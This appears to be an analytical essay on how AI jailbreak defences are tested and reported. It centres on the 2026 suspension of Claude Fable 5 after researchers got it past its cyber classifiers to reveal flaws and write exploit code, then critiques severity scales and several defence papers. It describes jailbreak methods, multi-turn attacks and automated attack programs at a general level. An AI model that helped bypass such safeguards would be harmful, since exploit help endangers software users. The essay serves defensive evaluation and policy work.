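UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model solved the institute's hardest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute had expected the test to last for months. That version lacked the barriers against cyberattacks that OpenAI put in the public product, so the result shows how much harm a successful jailbreak could do, but not how hard the jailbreak would be to find. Access before release helps answer both questions,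 and a headline about "government testing" may refer to either.

### A right to attack or a right to read

The American and British testers attacked these defences by agreement, but the Mythos 5.1 dispute shows that such agreements guarantee little. Laws and formal commitments can guarantee more, though several of them only let outsiders read documents, not test the defences.

| Arrangement | Who benefits | May they attack the defence? |
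| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary agreements with CAISI and UK AISI | The two institutes | Yes, while the developer consents |
| EU AI Act: the developer's own duties | The public, indirectly | No, the developer arranges the tests |
| EU AI Act: the Commission's power to evaluate | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Probably, within limits |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators whom a signatory takes on | Yes, on terms that remain vague |
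| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | The public | No, they can read the developer's reports |
| US demand for incident reports | The US government | No, it receives reports |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but this requirement alone doesn't give outsiders access. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API (a connection that lets programs send queries to the model) or other technical means, including the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses.

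This power comes closest of these arrangements to a right to attack, but only the Commission holds it, so independent researchers can't invoke it. The Commission may use it when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied with the Act, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It is unclear how far the power reaches beyond the model, since Hurel and colleagues class safety filters as part of the surrounding system, which the Act regulates separately. If the Commission asked only for API access, its experts would see much less of a defence than UK AISI saw by agreement in 2025.

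The EU's voluntary code of practice describes better access. Developers who sign it commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including the model's internals and unprotected versions where appropriate. An evaluator could do serious work on those terms, but "sufficient" has no agreed meaning, and developers and evaluators are likely to disagree about it most when the evaluator wants something sensitive.

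California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. Readers can use this to identify a developer that gave no outside evaluators access, but they can't demand access themselves. According to Rozen, President Trump's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents. Those reports don't entitle readers to access either, and though they may reveal that a defence failed, they arrive after the attack.

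OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that the US federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI, because no state could match its expertise and access. This would give American testers a firmer position than a voluntary agreement does, but it would also make the quality of the evidence depend heavily on one government. Such a law should therefore specify whether testers may attack the complete defence, what inside access they get, and whether they may publish results that embarrass the developer or the White House.

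## Deciding what a successful attack proves: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market after learning that researchers had found a way round its defences. Anthropic later confirmed that the attack had worked but disagreed with the government about how much that mattered.

### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme.

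Before the launch, testers from the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At launch, the company warned that narrower jailbreaks exist for every defence in the industry, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

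Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms. The US government learned of Amazon's report. According to a Politico account relayed in *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, by the Ukrainian outlet Компьютерное Обозрение, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

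On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

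The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often.

### Was the defence bypassed?

Fable 5 did something that its classifiers were supposed to stop, so the researchers bypassed the defence. Anthropic accepts this but calls it a borderline case. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin" and says that the technique got only requests within that margin past the classifiers.

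Anthropic's rules don't fully support that description. In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. Finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk, and the classifiers let many such requests through. Developing exploits counts as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models could write. The exploit code in Amazon's case may have been too simple to help anyone, but by this list it fell outside the margin. The list describes the classifiers in July, and the rules may have been different in June.

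Anthropic's account also became more serious as the company learned more. Its 12 June statement described a few minor, already known flaws and didn't mention exploit code. By then the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, although the company had reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order.

Anthropic had said that nobody found a universal jailbreak in its tests, and the bypass is consistent with that. The bypass would have refuted a claim that Fable 5 never writes exploits for the public, but Anthropic had not claimed this. Anthropic had also warned about narrow jailbreaks, and in doing so came close to predicting what happened.

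### How widely did the method work?

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic. In its first statement, Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to fix flaws in one codebase.

A method that has worked on a few forbidden tasks may also work on many others. To show that it is narrow, somebody has to try it on other forbidden tasks and see it fail. Suppose a tester gets Tansy, the hypothetical chatbot, to answer two of 100 forbidden questions and stops without trying the rest. Tansy's maker can fairly say that the tester demonstrated only two successes, but it would have to try the other 98 questions before it could say that the method works on only two.

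Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so it may well have run such a test. But its announcement doesn't list other tasks or give a success rate for the technique, so readers can't check whether the word "narrow" is accurate.

### Did it give attackers anything new?

Anthropic also tried the tasks on weaker models. Many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from China, found the same flaws. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company doesn't report how many attempts each model needed or how much help it got. If the comparison was fair, the specific results in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already easy to get.

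The comparison is much weaker evidence of what else the technique could have produced. If every model can find a flaw, the fact that Fable 5 found it doesn't show whether Fable 5 would also have revealed flaws that only it can find. A better test would use difficult flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Testers would apply Amazon's technique to Fable 5 and count how many of those flaws it revealed. If it revealed none, Anthropic would have strong evidence that the technique was harmless. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but doesn't say whether it looked for them in this way.

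### Who was entitled to judge?

The government had the legal power to act, but it made no public technical case for doing so. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Most of the complaints officials made to the news site Axios, as relayed in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, were about Anthropic's conduct. One complaint was that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the creation of a clearinghouse that could approve new models, which a June executive order had called for, although the scheme was supposedly voluntary. One official also complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic did know this, and had said so openly.

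Caution was still reasonable. Anthropic had said publicly that the model behind Fable 5's classifiers was exceptionally good at hacking, and Amodei had said in 2023 that a jailbreak could be "life or death". An official who believed those warnings might not want to wait two weeks to find out how broadly a new technique worked. That would justify a short pause while experts tested the technique. It is harder to see why the pause should have depended on a user's nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

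Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also argues that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. That argument is sound if every current defence has narrow jailbreaks, which the evidence so far supports. But Anthropic was judging its own product while losing sales every day.

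Amazon stood to lose money from the shutdown that its own researchers' work had set off. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and might invest $20 billion more, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Amazon is therefore unlikely to have exaggerated the finding to hurt Anthropic, but its investment doesn't show how serious it thought the finding was. Anthropic says that Amazon took part in the review, but not whether Amazon agreed with the review's conclusion.

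The clearest outside support came from an open letter in which more than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Alex Stamos and Katie Moussouris, asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the controls took useful tools away from defenders while Chinese open models were only months behind. Many signatories work for security companies that could use the models, so they had an interest in the outcome too. They also argued from what other models can do in general, and did not claim to have repeated Amazon's test. Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, agreed that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but said it knew very little about the specifics.

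CAISI was probably in the best position to judge, because it tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both are "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's summary of their view, with no figures. If it is accurate, it also counts against the suspension, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the letter. According to Politico, the two sides agreed during their talks that the government had no clear way to assess such an incident.

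### What the word "universal" captures

The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks makes most sense for harms that take many steps, which are the kind that Davies and his team at UK AISI concentrate on. If somebody needs ten correct answers to make a weapon, and a jailbreak gets each one with a 50% chance, the chance of getting all ten is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

With a 95% chance for each answer, it rises to about 60%. The calculation shows why breadth can matter so much, though it assumes that the answers are independent and that the attacker has no other method.

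Breadth matters less in cybersecurity. A thief breaking into a bank may need only one flaw in software the bank uses, so a jailbreak that yields only that flaw would be enough. Anthropic accepts this in its July document, where it says that one severe result, such as an unknown critical flaw in common software, can justify an urgent response even if the technique is narrow. "No universal jailbreak" is therefore more reassuring about biological weapons than about hacking.

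Developers and testers also disagree about how many harmful requests a jailbreak must work on to count as "universal". Anthropic's 2025 paper required success on the vast majority of queries in a field, and its private bounty required success on all ten questions. FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of harmful requests. In June 2026 Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors", without giving a percentage. A method that works on 70% of forbidden requests would fail the first three tests, so a developer could accurately call it non-universal. Most readers would take that to mean something much less serious.

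Anthropic now divides jailbreaks into three kinds:

- minor ones, which reach only into the safety margin or sometimes into ambiguous requests
- narrow harmful ones, which unlock some specific dangerous behaviour
- universal ones

This is an improvement because it separates a harmless success from a dangerous one. But the developer still decides where the margin ends, and if it decides after seeing the attack, it can put almost any embarrassing result inside the margin. Publishing the list of forbidden tasks before the tests begin makes this much harder.

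An earlier dispute over Fable 5 shows how hard such a result can be to judge from outside. Soon after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got forbidden material on cyberattacks and chemistry from the model. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic may have been right, but readers can't check without knowing which requests the core safeguards cover.

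A developer can also dismiss narrow jailbreaks one at a time when the important question is what they do together. Suppose ten people each find a way past Tansy's defence, and each method works on a random 20% of forbidden requests. An attacker who collects all ten can expect to get answers to

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

of the requests, yet Tansy's maker could truthfully announce that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In practice, different methods often work on the same easy requests, so the combined figure would usually be lower. The maker can measure it directly by pooling all known methods and counting the requests that at least one of them gets answered.

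AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* takes the opposite view from Anthropic and warns that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous, citing the Fable 5 shutdown as an example. The warning is right, but the shutdown doesn't support it well because it is evidence of how the government reacted, not of what the jailbreak could do.

Later tests partly support Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's search covered cybersecurity and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But AI Frontiers reported in early August that someone had used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI's result doesn't rule one out for Fable 5.

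### What does "over 99%" measure?

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases, and that the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The company doesn't say what counts as a case. It might have sent one prompt repeatedly, used the same prompt on many pieces of software, or had people reword the prompt to get past the new classifier. Only the last would be an adaptive test. The other two would be static, and a good result on them would mostly show that the classifier had learned the example Anthropic trained it to catch.

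Anthropic would have needed 300 attempts with no successes, or about 630 with two, to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%. However many times it replayed one prompt, the results would not show how often a different wording would succeed.

A more useful test would give Amazon's researchers, or others with similar skills, a fixed number of hours to get past the new classifier. Anthropic could then report how many succeeded and how long they took. CAISI may have done something like this when it tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic's summary gives no details.

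Some readers will have understood a much larger claim, because the line under the headline of Jacobs's article says that the new safeguards block "nearly all known exploits". The article itself correctly limits the figure to Amazon's technique.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier stops more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, and users had already complained that Fable 5 was too strict. Anthropic gives a figure for the classifier's benefit but not for how many more harmless requests it stops, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the change was worthwhile.

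On Anthropic's own account, the new classifier's benefit may be small. When it blocks a request, the product sends the request to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that found the flaws Amazon reported. An attacker who wanted only those flaws might still get them. The classifier would be much more valuable if Amazon's technique could also have reached flaws that only Fable 5 can find, but Anthropic hasn't published the evidence needed to show whether it could.

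### A scale for jailbreaks

The software industry has rated the severity of software flaws for two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers what AI developers could learn from it. In June, jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent, although some organisations had their own scores. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. One aim was to agree on what "universal jailbreak" means, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

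In November the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a very similar scale for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware noted the resemblance in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's scale.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain over existing tools | Top score for expert-level results with severe consequences | Top score if the model can do about as much as it could without safeguards |
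| Breadth | Zero if the technique works on only one software flaw | Top score if it works, without redesign, for two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of use | High if the model does most of the work | Top score if a novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Top score if the technique is public | Top score if anyone can look it up |
| If there is no gain | Scoring stops at the lowest level | Usual company policies and software ratings apply |
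| Final rating | Five levels, from "none" to "critical" | From "low" to "critical" |

Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, Amazon's finding would get the lowest rating if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same things. It wouldn't matter how widely the technique worked or how easy it was to use. On those facts the rating seems fair, but it depends entirely on the comparison with weaker models. In June the government and Anthropic had no shared way to argue about severity. With a scale like this, officials could at least have challenged that comparison and asked for the technique to be tried on harder flaws.

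The first score also depends on what the researcher chose to demonstrate. A careful researcher will use old, minor flaws, because exposing a new flaw in a bank's software could help criminals. The report will then show little gain, even if the technique could do much more. Raters therefore need to test the technique privately on harder tasks before they score it zero.

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic's draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

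This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but developers could again point to each other's models, this time to justify a score of zero for a jailbreak that works on all of them. *Quantifying the Unruly*, from the security group 0DIN, describes an earlier score that avoids this problem by treating a jailbreak as worse when it affects more companies and models.

Adding scores together can also give very different techniques the same starting level. In Anthropic's draft, a technique that gives experts severe results on one task, but is very hard to find and use, could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, while a weak technique could score 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Yet the first might expose an unknown flaw in a payment system. Anthropic partly solves this by treating the total as a minimum, which raters may increase if they think the danger is greater, but the final rating then depends a lot on who the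 raters are.

Anthropic's draft doesn't specify who would settle a disagreement. The Frontier Model Forum lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their staff know these systems better than almost anyone, but a high rating could delay a company's product or bring another government order. Someone outside the company should assign any rating that could have such effects, or at least check it.

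The Forum's scale may also make the word "universal" less appealing. A jailbreak can get the top score for breadth by working on two unrelated kinds of attack, which is far less than working on the vast majority of requests in a field. A developer using this scale could not dismiss such a jailbreak as narrow.

None of this was settled by December 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum planned to test version 1.0 of the scale on different jailbreaks and was taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advised people not to rely on the scale in the meantime.

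### The new reporting programme

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic's earlier bounties set fixed questions and gave the largest rewards for universal jailbreaks. The new programme invites reports of any potential cyber jailbreak, so it should bring in more findings like Amazon's. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

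Anthropic will review the reports itself and has promised to tell the government about significant ones. Its announcement doesn't mention payment or protection from account bans. A researcher who thinks Anthropic has underrated a finding can still take it to the government. But officials will need their own way to test the claim to avoid another shutdown based on a report they can't assess.

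## Writing and reading a robustness claim

Developers and researchers have no common way to report how well a defence held. Nasr and colleagues found no shared test procedure for the twelve defences they attacked, so they followed each paper's own procedure and added some tests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the same problem for defences against biological weapons.

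### Five steps towards a written claim

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (February 2025) sets out a five-step procedure that also works as an outline for a written claim.

The developer first states what its defences must achieve, and can start from its own usage policy. If the policy forbids malicious cyberattacks, the defences must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. Taken literally, this requirement is not met if even one user succeeds. The AI Security Institute recommends that the developer also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes, so that testers can check whether the defences meet the requirement.

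Next, the developer lists and describes its defences. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections, includes a checklist that would make this list more useful. The checklist covers what information a defence needs, where it intervenes, which kinds of attack its makers tested and which they left out.

The third step is to gather evidence. The institute accepts several kinds, including static tests, automated attacks, and red teaming of the whole product or of single parts. It wants outsiders to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. GovAI's report adds two figures that developers often omit, the share of harmless requests blocked and how well the model performs once somebody has got past its defences.

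New jailbreaks appear after release, so the developer then plans when to test again, and a written claim needs a date. GovAI also proposes that developers report on each major version of a product separately, since the same model may have different defences on different platforms.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explains why. Clymer and colleagues' calculation of expected harm is one way to decide. The institute sees value in showing the explanation to outside reviewers and publishing it, with parts removed if necessary. To make the procedure easier to follow, it also wrote a short template of concrete questions for developers to answer as they assess their defences.

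The procedure's main weakness is that the developer both sets the requirement and decides whether it has been met. A vague requirement makes that decision easy. Publishing the requirement before the tests begin would help, because the developer could not adjust it to fit the result.

### Three papers and their attackers

Few papers follow this outline, so readers often have to work out the claim themselves. Three papers from 2026 show how much such a claim depends on the attacker.

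*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a jailbreak defence with two checks. One turns the request into a structured outline, rewrites the request from that outline alone and looks for anything important that went missing. The other checks the original request for harmful intent. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) calculates a risk score from the model's internal states just before it replies, and pushes the reply towards a refusal if the score is high. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tests six defences published by others.

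| Paper | Attacker it assumes | Attacks it used | Headline result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yin and colleagues | Sends text and sees only the final outcome | About 3,700 fixed prompts, then three automated attack programs | 3.3% attack success on the fixed prompts |
| Song and colleagues | Has white-box access to substitute models but black-box access to the target, and doesn't know its defence | Existing jailbreaks and collections of harmful requests | About 92% of prompts classified correctly, and average harm scores below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
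| Pratap and colleagues | Has black-box access and doesn't know which defence is in place | 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and conversations that spread a request over four messages | 13.3% attack success with no defence, 10.7% to 16.0% with one |

DoubtProbe's 3.3% attack success rate is an average over nine sets of prompts. The rate was zero or close to it on seven sets, but the model refused every prompt in one of those seven even without the defence. On a set of role-play jailbreaks, the rate was 24.9%.

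Yin and colleagues then ran three attack programs that could revise their attempts in response to the defended system. These succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests. An attacker who ran all three would have succeeded on between 22 and 36 requests, depending on how much the successes overlapped. The main results don't include the same attacks on the undefended model, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from DoubtProbe.

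The strongest claim these results support is that three general-purpose attack programs with black-box access each got answers to at most 22% of the test requests on one open model, and that about 1.9% of harmless requests were refused. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose to 4.6% when a different model ran the defence. The 3.3% figure supports a claim only about people who paste in old prompts.

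AISA's figures aren't attack success rates. The 92% includes harmless prompts that the system correctly let through. The harm scores are averages, and Song and colleagues take an average below 2 as a sign of reliable protection. But if a share p of replies scores the maximum of 5 and the rest score 1, the average is

1 + 4p

An average of 1.5 could therefore mean that one reply in eight was fully harmful. AISA's highest average was 1.99, which could mean one in four. The true share may be much lower, but readers can't tell unless the paper reports it.

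It is realistic to assume that attackers practise on substitute models, but harder to justify assuming that they don't know the defence, because the AISA paper describes the method. An attacker who suspected that a company used AISA could build a copy and practise on it. JBShield, which also relied on a model's internal states, did badly once attackers knew its design. AISA's results support the claim that it recognises most known jailbreaks on small open models and makes the replies less harmful on average. They don't show how well it withstands attacks designed to defeat it.

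### When a weak attack is enough

Pratap and colleagues chose an attacker who doesn't adapt. They argue that if a defence's assumptions fail against ordinary public jailbreaks, its makers can't excuse the failure by pointing to how the defence might do against adaptive ones. This argument is sound, because an adaptive attacker can also use a public jailbreak. But passing this static test, even by stopping all 100 prompts, would show little about whether a defence could withstand an adaptive attacker.

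Whether such a failure is decisive also depends on what the defence's makers claimed. Perplexity filtering, one of the six, flags text that is statistically unlike ordinary writing. It flagged none of the prompts at any of five settings. But its designers had said that it doesn't catch jailbreaks that people write by hand, so the test didn't refute their claim. The test does show that someone who runs a model at home and relies on this filter has almost no protection from the jailbreaks on public forums.

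The models differed widely, which the paper's averages don't show. With no defence, four of the six refused all 100 jailbreaks, so the 13.3% average came entirely from the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make a model less safe. With SmoothLLM, which takes a majority vote over several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt, the attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. That may be a real effect, but their result for Erase-and-Check gives reason for doubt. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of a prompt and blocks the prompt if what remains looks harmful. Because it can only block prompts, it can't make a model more willing to help, yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-r1 rose from 0% to 11% with it in place. Something else must have caused that rise, perhaps chance or errors by the judge. The team made 30 such comparisons without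 correcting for their number, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant by chance.

The evidence supports the more modest claim that, at their standard settings, none of the five defences tested on single messages consistently protected against fluent jailbreaks already in circulation.

The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. It raised an alarm in only 12% of successful jailbreaks and in 15% of the other conversations. Its designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own test. Pratap and colleagues had to supply part of its decision rule, so the original might do better. Even so, their results show that testing single messages isn't enough. DeepSeek-r1 refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks when undefended, but attackers succeeded in 76% of the longer conversations.

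### Two versions of the same 2%

The maker of Tansy, the hypothetical chatbot, announced "2% attack success" and gave no further detail. It could have written this instead:

> In November 2026, twelve outside specialists tried to get usable answers from Tansy to 50 forbidden requests about dangerous chemicals. A university wrote the requests beforehand, chose the specialists and paid them a bonus for each success. The specialists knew the design of Tansy's classifier but not its weights. They saw only Tansy's reply or the word "blocked", and each had 40 hours and unlimited queries. The company did not suspend their accounts, though under its usual rules it would have done so after 90 minutes on average. Two chemists judged the answers. Together, the specialists got a usable answer to one request (2%). The same version of Tansy, which all customers use, blocked 0.4% of 20,000 harmless messages.

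Or it could have written this:

> In March 2026, two company engineers sent Tansy 500 jailbreaks from a public collection, once each, and did not revise the ones that failed. The collection was older than Tansy's classifier. The engineers used internal accounts, which are exempt from the company's suspension rules. A language model judged the replies and marked ten (2%) as harmful. The engineers tested a prototype and did not measure how many harmless messages it blocked.

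Both statements are honest, and the second rests on more data. With ten successes in 500 attempts, the company could say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3.4%. With one success in 50 requests, it could say only that the rate is below about 9%. But the 3.4% limit applies to single attempts with jailbreaks from that collection, and few attackers would stop after one attempt.

The first statement is persuasive because the specialists could keep trying. The 2% remained after 480 hours of work by people who knew the design, so an attacker with less time and skill would probably do worse. Judging by the suspension figure, an ordinary customer would probably have had even more trouble.

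A reader can still disagree with the first statement and point to exactly where. Forty hours each may be too short a test if the forbidden subject is nerve agents. The statement doesn't cover someone with a stolen copy of the classifier, or specify whether the one successful answer concerned a minor detail or the hardest step. The second statement leaves much less to argue about because it contains almost no information about anyone trying to beat Tansy.

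### Signs of a weak claim

If a developer only replayed old attacks, the description of the test will usually give the name of a public collection and the number of prompts, but not the hours spent or the number of queries per target. The DoubtProbe results include both a replay and a live version of one attack, the rewriting program PAIR. Prompts that PAIR had produced earlier succeeded 4.9% of the time, while PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests when it could respond to the defended system. The tests were small and counted success differently, so the gap may not be exact, but the live attack succeeded more often, as expected.

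Generic attacks are harder to spot, because a paper may call them adaptive. A reader can look for a passage that explains what the attackers changed for this particular defence. If the same program could have attacked any other defence with the same settings, it wasn't adapted to this one. All three programs in the DoubtProbe test responded to results, but Yin and colleagues don't describe redesigning any of them around the two checks.

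A generic attack can also fail because its settings are wrong. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a shared test from an industry and academic consortium, compares settings for each attack on about 15 trial prompts before using it. It warns that the success rate reported in an attack's original paper may not hold under the benchmark's conditions.

An unchecked judge usually shows up as a missing error rate. The paper names the language model that marked the replies but doesn't report how often people agreed with it. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human verdicts on 596 replies. A classifier built for the job caught 97% of the harmful replies, and about 84% of the replies it marked as harmful really were. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. The true rate can be estimated as

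measured rate × share of flagged replies that are harmful ÷ share of harmful replies that the judge flags

Suppose the judge in Tansy's second statement was right about 90% of the replies it flagged but caught only 6% of the harmful ones. The true attack success rate would then be about 30%, rather than Tansy's 2%. Gao recommends that papers report both kinds of error and correct the attack success rate for false alarms. But correcting only for false alarms would lower Tansy's figure to 1.8%, which is further from the true rate.

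The developer also has to check the judge on replies from the same test. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges that work well on one model's replies become less reliable when the model, the attack or the defence changes. Pratap and colleagues had three people check some of their judge's verdicts, but their description of the check omits the number of verdicts checked and the judge's error rate.

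When a developer has chosen its own testers, the announcement may mention "external experts" without giving their names, number, hours or terms of payment. This doesn't make the result false. Yin and colleagues and Song and colleagues tested their own defences, as most researchers do, and Yin and colleagues published figures that weaken their headline claim. There is more reason for concern when a company can also choose which results to publish. Readers should check whether anyone else tested the product and whether the company could have stopped them from publishing.

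Outsiders can't repeat a test if the code, data or product is unavailable, as Derya and Sunar found with JBShield. Pratap and colleagues released their prompts and test records but left out the harmful replies. Anyone who doubts the rise on Phi-4 can therefore rerun the attacks, but can't check whether the original replies that the judge marked as harmful were in fact harmful.

Another warning sign is a claim that omits how often the defence refuses harmless requests. In the DoubtProbe tests, SmoothLLM had the lowest attack success rate of any defence, 0.4%, but it refused 96% of harmless requests. Pratap and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 15.2% for the same method, with other models, prompts and settings. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing rates measured under such different conditions, and either attack success rate alone would badly mislead a buyer.

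### What a developer may keep secret

Some details should stay private. Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions, or a detailed list of the answers that would count as success, helps criminals. A developer can also withhold secrets that it can quickly replace, such as a classifier's exact threshold. Test attacks become much less useful once they are public, because developers can train their models on them. The AI Security Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see all of them.

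These reasons don't apply to most of what a robustness claim should contain. An attacker gains very little from learning how many people tested Tansy, how long they spent, what they could see, how often the judge was wrong or how many harmless messages the classifier blocked, so security is not a good enough reason for a company to withhold this information.

The company that makes Tansy can keep the design private and still give it to the testers. If the defence holds only against people who don't know the design, the company should state that in its claim and plan for a leak.

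Where openness would be dangerous, the best substitute is a named outside evaluator who sees everything and writes the public statement. The evaluator should disclose whether the developer could edit the statement, and should include in the test some forbidden requests the developer has never seen, to check that the defence wasn't trained just to pass that test.

Good private records help too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes internal records of where each attack came from, the code that runs it and the results of checking it, which an auditor could examine later. The paper also makes the rest of its results easier to trust because it reports that one of its rules for excluding models from the test failed for one system, and explains how the next version will prevent this.

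A developer can also prove that it didn't change the list of forbidden requests after testing began. Before testing, it publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. An auditor who later receives the list can recompute the code and compare the two. The fingerprint doesn't show that the requests were difficult or well chosen, so the auditor still has to read them.
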